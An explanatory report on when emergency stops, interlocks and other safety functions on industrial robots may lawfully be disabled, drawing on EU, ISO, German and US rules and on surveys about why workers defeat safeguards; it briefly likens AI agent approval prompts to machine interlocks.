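# When emergency stops and safety functions may be disabled on autonomous machines and AI systems

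## What stops and safeguards do, and what it means to disable one

Machines that move under their own control have safety functions, meaning functions whose failure can immediately increase the risk to people nearby. Examples include the switch that stops a robot when someone opens its gate and the red emergency stop button on the control panel. Operators sometimes want to turn off a safety function temporarily to set up the machine, find a fault, make a repair or keep production going. Law and engineering standards permit this only in some circumstances. Operators of AI systems face a similar choice when deciding whether to switch off an approval step or a filter. Here, disabling a safety function means making it ineffective by any means, with or without permission.

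Suppose a technician's robot, which works inside a fenced cell, keeps dropping parts. To find out why the gripper slips, she has to stand nearby and watch it close while the robot is moving, but opening the gate stops the robot. DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from the German statutory accident insurers, accepts that some setup work has to happen inside the fence. What she may do depends on which of several different things she wants to switch off.

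### Four ways to stop a robot, and one way to hold up an AI agent

The normal stop ends the robot's work in routine operation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets safety rules for the design of machinery, requires a control that brings the machine safely to a complete stop and takes priority over the start controls. The regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to the testing company Intertek (2025). After the stop, the machine must cut the energy to the motors concerned. If production requires the motors to stay powered, the regulation allows an "operational stop" instead, provided the control system monitors and maintains the standstill.

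An emergency stop is for danger that is present or about to arise. Under ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for this function, a single human action must start it, and the stop command must then hold until a person deliberately resets it. The reset must permit a restart without causing one. The standard also calls for a design that lets people press the button without first weighing the consequences. This is sensible, because someone who wonders whether it will ruin a batch may press too late. But Universal Robots, a robot manufacturer, tells customers not to use the button for production stops, shift changes or lunch, because each emergency stop wears the brakes, which are designed for a limited number of such stops.

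The gate triggers a stop without anyone pressing a button. It is a guard, meaning a physical barrier, fitted with an interlock, a device that prevents the robot from starting while the gate is open and triggers a stop if someone opens it. Other safeguards, such as light curtains and laser scanners, need no barrier and trigger the stop when they detect a person. The motion has to end before anyone can reach it, and DGUV tells designers to assume that a person walks or reaches in at 1.6 metres per second. If a robot needs half a second to come to rest, a person covers 80 centimetres in that time, so a gate closer to the hazard than that also needs a lock that holds it shut until the danger has passed. The European Union requires that a missing or failed component in an interlocking guard stop the machine or prevent it from starting, so a broken gate switch should leave the robot idle.

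The gate and the emergency stop button have separate functions, though people confuse them partly because both may stop the arm in much the same way. DGUV expects every industrial robot to have one input for external safeguards and another for external emergency stops, and someone who bridges the safeguard input with a wire can leave the emergency stop working.

Before repairing the robot, the technician needs to isolate it, because stops and safeguards alone do not make it safe to repair. She disconnects the machine from all its energy sources, locks the disconnecting switch if reconnection could endanger anyone, and releases any energy left in springs or pressure vessels. A robot that is standing still may only be waiting for a signal, and DGUV describes how a tool or workpiece can trigger its next movement by accidentally affecting one of the many sensors in the cell. ISO notes that an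 emergency stop does not count as protection against unexpected start-up. Even with the power off, an arm can sink under its own weight, so DGUV also calls for supports or mechanical locks. The technician can isolate the robot to change its gripper, but not when she needs to watch the gripper move.

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or sending messages. Its operator may add an approval prompt, which makes the agent wait for a person's consent before it acts. Like an interlock, the prompt activates without anyone having noticed a danger, but the protection then depends on a person's judgement, as it does with an emergency stop. Refusing one action does less than stopping the system, because work that the agent has already started may continue.

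### What goes missing when each one is off

An emergency stop works only if somebody sees the danger, understands it and reaches the button in time. The person best placed to notice the danger may also be the one whose hand is in the gripper. DGUV gives 250 millimetres per second as the reduced speed for setting work on robots. At that speed the arm travels 25 centimetres during one second of hesitation, compared with two metres at two metres per second.

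If the technician disables an interlock and relies on the emergency stop, she replaces a protection that works without anyone's attention with one that depends on hers. The emergency stop is therefore a poor replacement for the gate. The European Union and ISO both state, in nearly the same words, that an emergency stop backs up other safeguards and does not substitute for them.

If someone instead disconnects the emergency stop and leaves the gate switch working, the change is easier to overlook because production runs as before, possibly for years. But the gate switch responds only to whether the gate is closed. It does nothing for a colleague shut inside the cell, or when a clamp works loose and the robot starts to throw parts. The emergency stop covers dangers that the designer did not foresee or could not detect, as long as a person can detect them. This helps to explain why the law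 requires the emergency stop, unlike some other safeguards, to be available at all times.

### Four kinds of disabling

People in workshops tend to use "bypassing" for anything that keeps a machine running when a safeguard would have stopped it. These cases differ in who decided on the bypass, what protection replaces the safeguard, and how the safeguard is restored.

| | Who decided | What replaces the lost protection | How the function comes back |
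|---|---|---|---|
| Operating mode | The designer, in advance; an operator selects the mode | Limits built into the mode, such as slow movement only while the operator holds a switch | Leaving the mode restores it |
| Muting | The designer; the safety control system carries it out | The set conditions, which should hold only when no person is at risk | Automatically, when the conditions end |
| Bypass | A person with authority, for a limited time | Compensating measures, which that person specifies beforehand | A person removes the bypass or a timer ends it |
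| Defeat | Often whoever found the stop inconvenient | Nothing, or too little | Only if somebody undoes it |

Muting, the least familiar of these, is when the safety control system automatically suspends a safeguard for a short time. For example, a light curtain across the exit of a packing cell would normally stop the line each time a finished pallet passed through. The system can suspend the curtain for those few seconds, when other sensors show a pallet in the right place, and restore it afterwards. Muting would not help the technician, because the safeguard has to detect a person at the gate.

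DGUV gives a good example of a bypass involving the teach pendant, the hand-held unit used to program a robot. The pendant has its own emergency stop, wired so that unplugging the pendant breaks the circuit and halts the whole system. Where several robots share one pendant, staff have to unplug it while the line is running. DGUV describes a circuit that bridges the gap during the change, with a timer that limits the bridging to a few minutes because a push-button can stick and people wedge buttons down for convenience. The example is in slight tension with the rule that emergency stops stay available. It also doesn't fit neatly into the table, because a designer built the circuit but a person decides each time to use it. On the third question, the timer ends the bypass without anyone having to remember to do so.

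*Safety of machinery* (2024), ISO's standard for interlocks on guards, defines "defeat" as a reasonably foreseeable action, by hand or with readily available objects, that puts an interlock out of action, so that the machine runs in a way its designer did not intend or without the protection it needs. The objects it lists include screws, coins, adhesive tape, string and spare actuators, which are the parts on a gate that the switch detects when the gate is closed. The technician could tape a spare actuator to the switch and have the gripper moving within a minute. The robot would then run at production speed with the gate open, and would still do so for the next person, who has no reason to suspect anything.

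An instruction from her supervisor would make no difference under ISO's definition, which depends on how people end up using the machine and has no exception for permission. A signature shows who made the decision. If nothing adequate replaces the gate, the supervisor has authorised a defeat, however carefully the form is filled in.

If the robot has a suitable built-in operating mode, that would serve her better. In that mode, which is selected with a key, the safeguard is off and the robot makes only restricted movements under her direct control.

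### Risk, and the order in which to reduce it

These options can be compared by their risk, which the European Union defines as a combination of the probability and the degree of the injury that can arise in a hazardous situation. Opening the gate makes it far more likely that a hand will be in the gripper's way, but it doesn't change the gripper's force, so the worst possible injury stays the same. Slow movement reduces both the probability and the degree of injury, because the technician has more time to pull back and the blow is softer if she doesn't. DGUV judges that a robot moving at 250 millimetres per second generally presents only a bumping hazard, though it advises going slower still where something could crush or shear.

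Accident counts are a weak guide to how dangerous a robot is when its safeguards are disabled. From 2005 to 2012, DGUV recorded between 138 and 377 notifiable accidents a year in Germany on robots and similar automatic handling systems. Between 3 and 15 of these a year were serious, a category that includes lost limbs and deaths. Germany had about 162,000 robot systems installed at the end of that period, but the figures mostly cover robots behind working fences. DGUV lists bypassed safeguards among the causes without giving their share, so no one can work out from these totals how dangerous an hour with the gate open is.

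The European Union requires manufacturers to reduce risk in three steps, taken in a fixed order. First, they remove the hazard through design, or make it as small as they can. Second, they add protective measures, such as guards and interlocks, against the hazards they can't remove. Third, they inform users of the remaining risk and specify any training or protective equipment that people need. The steps that depend least on people's behavior come first. A gripper too weak to injure a hand is harmless even to a careless person, and an interlocked gate protects anyone who opens it, but a warning sign works only for people who read it, believe it and remember it.

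Disabling a safeguard tends to move protection down this order. The technician loses a measure from the second step and is usually given one from the third instead, such as an instruction to keep her hands clear. A good replacement stays as high in the order as the job allows. The emergency stop does not replace the lost safeguard, because ISO classes it as a complementary measure, used in addition to safeguards.

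Some of the terms may change, because ISO 12100, the general standard that supplies many of these definitions, dates from 2010 and is being revised. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the successor, modifies the terms. A later draft was open for comment until 14 September 2026, according to the German standards institute's entry for it, DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026). The order of the three steps should stay the same, because the European Union has written it into the regulation.

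### The questions, in order

A decision to disable a safety function has to answer six questions, and the sequence matters.

1. May this function be disabled at all? For some functions the answer is no, whatever the reason.
2. Can the need be removed? A camera in the cell, or a window in the right place, might show the technician her gripper with the gate shut.
3. How large is the added risk? This covers how bad the injury could be and how much likelier it becomes, for her and for anyone else who may walk in.
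4. What replaces the function while it is off?
5. Who authorises it? For troubleshooting in a special mode, DGUV asks for authorisation by management, and suggests that only one person enter while another watches from outside the fence.
6. What ends it? "When the job is done" is too vague if the job can run over a shift change. A timer or a key that someone has to hand back is better.

People under pressure tend to start with the fourth question because it feels practical, and they end up designing careful protection for work that nobody needed to do inside the fence. DGUV has a flow chart for one special case, a mode that lets a person watch a running process without holding down a switch. In it, the future user must convincingly explain why the mode is absolutely necessary before anyone assesses the risk. Technical measures come next, followed by any working rules the user can contribute.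 If the risk is still too high, the manufacturer must not provide the mode.

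## Which functions may be disabled and which may not

Nobody may switch off the emergency stop on a machine that can still run. Whether most other safety functions may be disabled depends on the kind of work, what protects people in the meantime, and the country where the machine is located.

### The emergency stop

Clause 4.1.1.2 of ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard, requires the emergency stop to be available and operational at all times and to override every other function in every operating mode. Section 1.2.4.3 of Annex III to the EU Machinery Regulation likewise requires it to work "regardless of the operating mode". The emergency stop must therefore still work in a setup mode or a mode for watching the process. The mode the operator selects overrides all other modes, but never the emergency stop.

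The 2015 edition of the standard still seems to be current, since StandICT.eu's catalogue entry, *ISO 13850:2015*, lists it as published. Where a standard for one type of machine differs from ISO 13850, the more specific standard takes precedence, but no standard can release a manufacturer from the regulation.

If pressing the emergency stop is dangerous, for example because the gripper drops a heavy part, the machine has a fault, and the owner should get it corrected rather than disconnect the stop. ISO requires that the stop not create additional hazards, so the designer chooses how sharply the machine brakes and, if necessary, the order in which its parts shut down. Other protection must also keep working when the machine stops. A magnetic chuck that holds a workpiece may need to stay powered, and the stop must not interfere with fire suppression or the release of trapped people.

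Requiring an emergency stop to work "at all times" makes sense only while there is something to stop. An electrician replacing a broken emergency stop button first isolates the machine, which stays off until the new button works.

Both texts protect the emergency stop function, which several buttons may provide. DGUV's circuit for changing a teach pendant bridges the pendant's own button for a few minutes, but this arguably complies with the rule as long as other buttons can still stop the same robots. The European Union also requires the buttons to be clearly visible and quickly accessible, so this argument wouldn't allow an owner to disconnect the button beside a hazard and rely on one across the hall.

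Some machines need no emergency stop. The European Union exempts machinery on which the device would not lessen the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not enable the special measures needed to deal with the risk. It also exempts portable machinery that a person holds or guides by hand. Such machinery must present no risk of running on after the operator releases the handles, so letting go largely serves the purpose of an emergency stop. ISO words this second exemption as "hand-held or hand-operated", which could include a fixed machine operated by hand, but the regulation's wording applies in the EU. Some separate provisions cover mobile machines because stopping them can itself be dangerous.

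These exceptions determine whether the manufacturer has to fit an emergency stop. They don't let anyone disable one that is already fitted, because the requirement that it always be available has no exceptions. Disconnecting a button that seems useless to the machine's owner can still endanger his colleagues. In an emergency, they would run to it without knowing it didn't work and lose seconds they could have used to do something else.

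### Safeguards, settings and software

The rules for guards, interlocks and scanners are less strict. Section 1.2.1 of Annex III of the EU regulation requires protective devices to "remain fully effective or give a stop command", so a light curtain that fails must halt the machine. The regulation also allows a lockable operating mode with the safeguard off, provided that the mode disables all other modes, allows only reduced-risk movement while the operator holds down a control, and prevents sensors from triggering any motion.

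Section 1.4.1 requires that safeguards not be easy to bypass or put out of action, but they do not have to be impossible to defeat. For instance, it should take tools to open or remove a fixed guard, but a fitter with a spanner can still do it. The section also asks for designs that, if possible, let people change tools and do maintenance without removing a guard or disabling a device. Guards should obstruct the view of the process as little as possible, and with a clearer view the technician might not have needed to go inside the fence.

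She could also weaken a safeguard by changing its settings. If she shrinks the zone that a laser scanner monitors, or raises the speed limit in setup mode, every device still looks normal. Section 1.2.1 requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. The design must prevent any change to settings or rules if it could lead to a hazardous situation, whether an operator or the machine itself makes the change.

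The rule expressly covers a machine that is still learning. For example, if a mobile robot's software adjusts routes to save time and the scanner keeps slowing the robot near a doorway, the software may choose another route but may not reduce the scanner's field. The regulation also requires machines with control systems that alter their own behaviour to stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times.

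Some changes are harmless, but someone has to judge which ones. The limits come from the manufacturer's assessment, so an operator who wants to change a limit should ask the manufacturer. Years without an accident at the old setting are little evidence that the new one is safe.

Software changes are hard to see, so the regulation also requires records of them. Under section 1.1.9, the machine must identify the software it needs for safe operation and collect evidence of interventions in its software, legitimate or not. Section 1.2.1 adds a log of interventions and of safety software versions, which must remain available for five years after each upload. If a self-altering machine relies on software for a safety function, data on its safety-related decisions must remain available for one year. Both the log and the decision data are exclusively for proving conformity in response to an authority's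 reasoned request, so an employer who wants to review bypasses would do better to keep a separate register.

The evidence rules would not detect a spare actuator taped to the gate switch, because the software and its configuration stay the same and the control system receives the same signal as from a closed gate. The rules will work better against tampering with the software or its configuration.

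The regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers machines that are new to the EU market, so a robot already in use in a factory does not need a log. Several industry associations want more time for the software rules. CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) objects that the harmonised standards, which show manufacturers how to comply, are not due until late 2026. According to *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* by IBF Solutions, a software vendor, the associations asked for a postponement to 11 December 2027 and estimated that compliance would cost more than one million euros per platform architecture.

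The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) had opposed an earlier version of the request, arguing that companies that had done nothing since the rules appeared would not use extra time either. The request does not seem to have succeeded so far. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice of 6 August from a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, still gives January 2027 as the starting date and mentions no delay.

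### Safety functions that use AI

Until July 2026, the EU's Machinery Regulation and its AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence, were both due to govern AI that a machine uses to detect people or prevent collisions. Annex I of the AI Act lists related product laws in two sections. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly to products under a law in Section A. Most of the Act does not apply to products under a law in Section B, and any equivalent requirements have to come through the product law.

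The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Manufacturers of AI safety components for machines therefore no longer have to meet the Act's own requirements on matters such as risk management, data governance and human oversight (Article 14), or its direct rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Only a few articles still apply, including the test for whether a system counts as high-risk.

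The European Commission must now add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028. Until harmonised standards for AI in machinery exist, a manufacturer who follows the AI Act's harmonised standards benefits from a presumption of conformity.

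The acts are still at an early stage, and EUROGIP described them as pending in August 2026. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an ETUC article from the same month, reports that the Commission has launched a proposal. ETUC fears a "two-year limbo" without equivalent protection and gives the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes.

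This fear is only partly justified. The July regulation also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for products in Section A to 2 August 2028, so machinery would have gained no earlier protection by staying there. The postponement caused the delay, since the whole Act would otherwise have applied by August 2027. ETUC also overstates its case when it says the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations, because the rules on self-altering control systems take effect in January 2027. However, those rules don't cover training data or bias, and nobody yet knows how faithfully the Commission will carry over the rest.

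It is also unclear how many machines this affects. An AI system in machinery counts as high-risk if it serves as a safety component and the product falls in a category for which the Machinery Regulation provides for third-party assessment. AI that only improves performance or convenience does not qualify. The UK government estimates that relatively few machines currently meet these conditions, according to the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy.

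The evidence for that estimate is thin. According to the Office for Product Safety & Standards' *Follow Up Response from DSC Meeting* (2026), officials consulted businesses in Belfast and found no local manufacturer of such products. They heard one anecdote about quarry excavators, possibly being developed in Asia, that learn and adapt to the landscape.

The Machinery Regulation's list of products for third-party assessment includes safety components with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". IBF Solutions reports that manufacturers complain that nobody has conclusively clarified what this phrase means. If it covers a person detector that was trained on examples at the factory and never changes afterwards, many more components could need third-party assessment than officials expect.

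The change matters less to someone who wants to switch off such a detector than the debate suggests, because the detector is a protective device and the regulation's rules on protective devices apply whatever technology it uses. The AI Act places duties on organisations that use high-risk systems, such as having competent people oversee them. But the delegated acts do not have to reflect those duties, so for machinery the user's obligations will have to come mainly from workplace law.

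### The user's duties

The Machinery Regulation mainly applies to whoever builds a machine, sells it or first puts it into service. Once the technician's robot is running, she and her employer must follow workplace safety law. Under the EU's framework directive on safety at work, 89/391/EEC, workers must use safety devices correctly and must not disconnect, change or remove them "arbitrarily". That wording leaves room for disabling a device for a good reason and on instruction, but a worker can't decide to do it alone.

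The EU directive on work equipment, 2009/104/EC, requires employers to maintain equipment throughout its working life so that it continues to meet the applicable safety requirements. If someone bridged a gate switch months ago and forgot about it, the employer is in breach even if nobody has been hurt.

An employer thinking of suspending a safeguard can sensibly start with the manual, since the manufacturer may already have provided a procedure for the job. The European Union requires manufacturers to describe the protective measures for adjustment and maintenance, and a safe way to clear blockages if these are likely. Manufacturers must also warn against forms of misuse known from experience and, where applicable, design the machine so that users can test its safety functions.

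An owner who permanently changes a machine can take on responsibilities close to a manufacturer's. Under the regulation, a modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and the machine then needs significant new protective measures. Both software and hardware changes can qualify. Whoever makes a substantial modification must carry out a new conformity assessment before putting the machine back into service. Ordinary repairs that leave the machine compliant do not count as substantial modifications.

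An owner who permanently removes an interlocked gate and installs a light curtain may therefore have taken on the manufacturer's responsibilities. Leaving out the light curtain would not avoid this, because the test is whether the machine needs new protection, and a robot without its gate clearly does.

### Maintenance in Germany and the United States

Employers have the best case for disabling a safeguard during maintenance. In Germany, section 10 of the Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health (*Betriebssicherheitsverordnung*) requires an employer who fully or partly disables the normal technical safeguards for such work to keep people safe by other suitable measures until the work ends. The same duty applies if the work exposes people to hazardous energy.

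TRBS 1112, the German technical rule on maintenance, gives details on how to comply with the ordinance. An employer who follows it may presume compliance on the points it covers, but may also choose another solution that is at least as safe. Maintenance is normally done on a stopped machine with its energy off and secured against reconnection. Any exception must be justified by the work itself, such as when a fault shows only while the machine is moving, and the employer must specify substitute measures in the risk assessment before the work starts.

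A bypass to deal with the technician's slipping gripper could qualify for this exception. The exception could not cover running production for a week with the gate open while a new switch is on order, since that isn't maintenance and the reason for the bypass ends when the machine goes back to making parts.

In the United States, bypassing a guard can trigger a duty to cut the machine's power. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) standard on hazardous energy, 29 CFR 1910.147, covers servicing during production if a worker has to remove or bypass a guard or other safety device, or put any part of the body into the place where the machine works on the material or into a related danger zone. Before they begin, the workers must isolate the machine, using locks or, in some cases, warning tags, and check that the isolation has worked. OSHA's machine guarding rules cover normal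 production instead.

OSHA makes an exception for minor tool changes, adjustments and other minor servicing during normal production. The work must be routine, repetitive and integral to using the equipment for production, and alternative measures must protect the worker effectively. Clearing a small jam that occurs several times a shift might qualify if the worker has sole control of a local switch that keeps the machine off. A job does not qualify just because it takes only a minute or because the exception would be convenient.

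Finding out why a gripper slips is neither routine nor repetitive, so the technician probably couldn't use this exception. When the work requires the machine to move, OSHA lets workers temporarily remove the locks to test or position it. They clear away tools and make sure everyone is safely positioned or out of the area before restoring the power. After the test, they isolate the machine again before continuing the repair.

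A German employer may therefore have more freedom to let her watch the moving gripper up close, provided that other measures protect her. Under the American procedure, she would alternate between isolating the machine and running short tests. The American rule is quite flexible for small routine jobs, since the exception requires only effective alternative protection, not a particular operating mode.

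A factory robot can usually be stopped while someone tests or repairs a protective function, but a process plant such as a refinery may have to keep producing. IEC 61511, the international standard for protective functions in process plants, allows a plant to keep operating during a bypass if a hazard analysis has established that compensating measures reduce the risk sufficiently.

### Permissions by function

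| Function | May anyone disable it? | Basis | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | No, as long as the machine can run | ISO, clause 4.1.1.2; European Union, Annex III, 1.2.4.3 | Nobody has the authority |
| Safeguard, in a built-in operating mode | Yes, within the limits of the mode | European Union, Annex III, 1.2.5 | The manufacturer provides the mode; the employer decides who may select it |
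| Safeguard, by muting | Yes, automatically and only while the set conditions hold | The manufacturer's risk assessment | The manufacturer |
| Safeguard, for maintenance in Germany | Yes, for the duration of the work and with other suitable measures | Section 10 of the German ordinance; TRBS 1112 | The employer |
| Safeguard, for servicing in the United States | Yes, after energy isolation; without it only for minor, routine servicing with effective alternative protection | OSHA 1910.147 | The employer |
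| Safeguard, to keep production going outside a permitted mode | No | Directives 89/391/EEC and 2009/104/EC in the EU; OSHA's guarding rules in the United States | Nobody has the authority |
| Limits and settings of a safety function | No, if the change could create a hazard | European Union, Annex III, 1.2.1 | The manufacturer, or whoever takes on a new conformity assessment |
| AI system that detects people | As for any other safeguard; further design rules must apply by 2 August 2028 | European Union, Annex III, 1.2.1 and 1.2.5 | As for any other safeguard |
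| Energy isolation during servicing in the United States | Only for a test or positioning, once everyone is safely placed | OSHA 1910.147 | The employer sets the procedure; the workers who applied the locks remove them |
| Protective function in a process plant | Yes, if a hazard analysis supports it and compensating measures are in place | IEC 61511 | The plant's operating company |

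## Why people disable safeguards, and how to remove the reason

The law does not let anyone defeat a safeguard just to keep production going, but people do it anyway. IFA, the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, surveyed workplace safety specialists between 2020 and 2022. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in February 2024, reports the answers of 839 people. On average, they estimated that safeguards were disabled on 27.2% of the machines in their companies, with 17.2% disabled temporarily for a particular task and 10% disabled permanently.

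Nobody inspected the machines to check these estimates. IFA recruited volunteers through trade fairs, seminars, trade journals and social media, and those who had seen many taped switches may have been more willing to answer. But most respondents were safety professionals, and workers have an obvious reason to hide taped switches from them. The estimates varied widely, and a simple average gives a workshop with five machines as much weight as a factory with five hundred. The survey is decent evidence that people often defeat safeguards, but 27.2% is not a measured rate for German machinery.

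### Has it become rarer?

An older German study gives a higher figure. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, surveyed about a thousand safety experts for HVBG, the accident insurers' federation at the time. The experts estimated, on average, that people had disabled almost 37% of protective devices. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines*, split this into 14% disabled permanently and 23% disabled temporarily.

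The closest comparison between the two surveys shows no fall in defeat, although the overall share was about a quarter lower in the second. The first survey covered only metalworking, where defeat seems to be especially common. In the IFA survey, respondents from the wood and metal industries put the share at 39.6%, compared with 22.4% in the chemical industry.

Even that comparison is unreliable, because the first survey measured the share of protective devices and the second the share of machines. If someone tapes over the switch on one of a machine's five interlocked gates, that counts as 20% of the devices but 100% of the machines. The same workshop could therefore report a much higher figure in the second survey. In the first survey, whose questionnaire DGUV reprints, respondents also gave an opinion about machines in general, while IFA asked its respondents about companies they knew.

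In the IFA survey, 57.3% of respondents thought that people defeated safeguards on fewer machines than ten years earlier, and 18.5% thought they did so on more. The majority may be right, but these percentages don't prove it.

### What operators gain

Respondents to the IFA survey most often said people defeat safeguards during troubleshooting and fault clearance (63.3%), followed by setup and adjustment (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). Like the technician's search for the gripper fault, these jobs often require people to watch the machine move or position it precisely. Interlocked gates and other movable guards were the most frequent targets, with 45.4% of respondents reporting that people defeated them frequently or permanently, compared with 14.9% for devices such as light curtains, which hinder the work less.

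The 2006 study has better evidence on motives because inspectors also examined 202 actual cases. They filled in a second questionnaire when they found a defeated safeguard or a worker told them about one, and asked the operators for their reasons when they could. The sample probably contains too many visible tricks, such as a spare actuator in a switch, and too few software changes.

According to the full report, which DGUV hosts, operators disabled safeguards mainly to work faster and see the process better. The machines were not especially old, since 58% dated from 1995 or later. On roughly 30 to 40% of the machines where people had disabled a safeguard for automatic operation or setup, there was no safe way to do the job with the safeguard working. On the others a safe way existed, but it could be slower or leave the operator unable to see. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), an article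 by one of the researchers, gives these as the reasons people disabled safeguards on those machines.

Disabling a safeguard took only about 12 minutes on average, and restoring it was usually quick too. But in 69% of cases where someone had disabled a safeguard for a particular task, it stayed off when the machine returned to automatic operation. The original reason no longer applied, so something else must explain why people left it off.

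One explanation is that operators saw little danger in disabling the safeguard. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), they rated the danger at 2.53 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. The researchers attribute the operators' lower ratings to experience, because every uneventful shift makes the machine seem safer. Inspectors see more accidents than most people, which may raise their ratings. But an operator's own experience is a poor guide to rare injuries. If a machine injures one operator in twenty each year, the other nineteen finish the year with no sign that anything is wrong.

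### Managers who let it pass

In the IFA survey, 50.7% of respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard. DGUV reports that in companies where managers tolerated defeated safeguards, 36.8% of respondents said that defeating one had caused an accident, compared with 17.9% in companies where managers did not. The estimated share of machines with defeated safeguards was also higher in the tolerant companies, at 33% compared with 22.9%.

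DGUV's web page *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* calls the link statistically significant. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that tolerance causes defeat or accidents. Respondents reported whether a superior had known of a defeated safeguard, and a manager is more likely to come across one in a factory that has many. An accident also tends to reveal who knew about a defeated safeguard. Some respondents were outside advisers, who may have answered for many companies and so had more chances to see both an accident and a tolerant manager.

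Company size may explain part of the link. Small firms reported more defeat of safeguards than large ones, and their managers were more often aware of it (59.1% against 45%). But that difference in awareness is modest, so size probably can't explain the whole link.

The 202 inspected cases are better evidence that management is a cause. In almost 60% of them, the company tolerated the disabling of the safeguard, and in about 14% it explicitly expected operators to work that way. An operator whose boss expects the gate switch to stay taped has little choice. Even without such an order, a manager who sees the tape and does nothing removes one of the few deterrents to leaving it there.

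In the IFA survey, 66.9% of respondents named a clear commitment by management as an effective measure, and 48.8% wanted management to take tougher action when people disabled safeguards. Punishment makes sense when someone ignores a safe and workable procedure, but if the machine has no such procedure, it would penalise people for doing the job they were given. A manager therefore has to find out first whether such a procedure exists, and ISO's standard for interlocks includes a method that helps with this.

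### The ISO method

ISO amended this standard in 2007 with additions titled "Design to minimize defeat possibilities". The corresponding clause in the third edition, from 2024, is headed "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat". The new heading describes the method better, because the method deals with the reasons for defeat before it deals with the switch.

*Stop manipulation* (2020), by the safety equipment manufacturer Pilz, reproduces the method's table and flow chart from the 2013 edition. The assessment is probably much the same today, because ISO's summary of the main changes in 2024 does not mention it. After meeting the basic requirements for the interlock, the designer follows the method's four steps.

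1. List the tasks that people carry out on the machine, such as setup, machining, changing a workpiece and troubleshooting. For each task, note the operating modes that permit it and whether anyone can do it without defeating the safeguard.
2. Rate what a person would gain by defeating the safeguard. The table has columns for speed, convenience, precision, visibility, less walking, fewer interruptions and several other benefits. A zero means no gain, one plus sign a minor gain and two a substantial gain.
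3. Remove or reduce the gain by changing the design or providing another operating mode.
4. If an incentive remains that the designer can't remove, make the safeguard harder to defeat.

Suppose the technician's gripper drops a part, which jams the conveyor inside the robot cell. Clearing the jam involves several tasks, and the gate hinders each one differently. The ratings below are illustrative, and a real assessment should get them from the people who clear the jams.

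| Task | Possible with the gate switch working? | Faster | Better view | Fewer interruptions | What would remove the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the jammed part | Yes, from outside the fence | + | ++ | 0 | A window or camera beside the conveyor |
| Pull it out | Yes, with the robot stopped | ++ | 0 | ++ | A gate close to the conveyor, and a control system that can resume the cycle after a reset |
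| Move the arm out of the way | No, if the cell has only an automatic mode | ++ | ++ | + | A setup mode with slow movement under the operator's control |
| Check that the next parts pass | Yes, from outside the fence | 0 | ++ | 0 | The same window or camera |

The third row is the most urgent. If the arm rests on the jammed part and the cell has no setup mode, the technician can't finish the job as the designer intended. She will probably tape the switch, and a warning sign on the gate won't change that. In the other rows, the job is possible but annoying, which may be enough reason to bypass the safeguard if the conveyor jams five times a shift.

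Preventing the jams would be better still. If the gripper stopped dropping parts, all four rows would disappear, along with the risk of someone reaching into the cell. The same applies to nuisance stops, including those on self-driving vehicles, because people have a reason to disable a safeguard that often stops a machine unnecessarily.

Making the switch harder to bypass makes sense only after these changes. One option is a coded actuator, which works only with a matching switch. ISO classes the coding as low if there are up to nine variants, medium from 10 to 1,000 and high above that. With high coding, a spare actuator from another gate is unlikely to work. For low or medium coding, Pilz calls for further measures, such as mounting the device out of reach or hiding it. At every coding level, the actuator also needs to be permanently attached to the gate, or someone could unscrew it and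 leave it in the switch.

Reversing the order would leave the incentive in place. Operators know the machine well and can look for a way to bypass the new switch on every shift. If they don't find one, they still can't see the gripper or move the arm, so clearing the jam takes as long as before. KANBrief also puts removing the incentive first and making bypassing harder second, and adds detection as a third measure. For example, a control system could flag a gate that has apparently stayed closed for a month on a machine that needs daily cleaning.

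The method is written for designers, but employers can also use it. DGUV offers a web application for the assessment and takes the strict view that a machine with a high incentive to defeat its safeguards is unsafe, so companies must not operate it. An employer who finds two plus signs in many places in the table should therefore call the manufacturer before warning staff again. Asking before buying the machine is easier still, but in more than half of the cases in the 2006 study, the company had not considered the wishes of operators or maintenance staff when it bought the machine.

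### A test in four factories

A designer can't know how much pressure there will be in a particular factory or what its managers will tolerate. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah, 2020) tests a tool that adapts the ISO 14119 method for companies that use machines. The tool lists 72 possible incentives, from poor visibility to a lack of management commitment. The paper uses "bypassing" for any disabling of a safeguard, authorised or not.

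Five safety practitioners applied the tool to 18 machines and 37 activities in four factories in Quebec. They found that workers bypassed safeguards in 20 of the activities, and that the most frequent incentives related to productivity. The practitioners chose the machines themselves and concentrated on activities where they knew of bypassing or thought it possible, so the result doesn't show that workers bypass safeguards in more than half of all activities.

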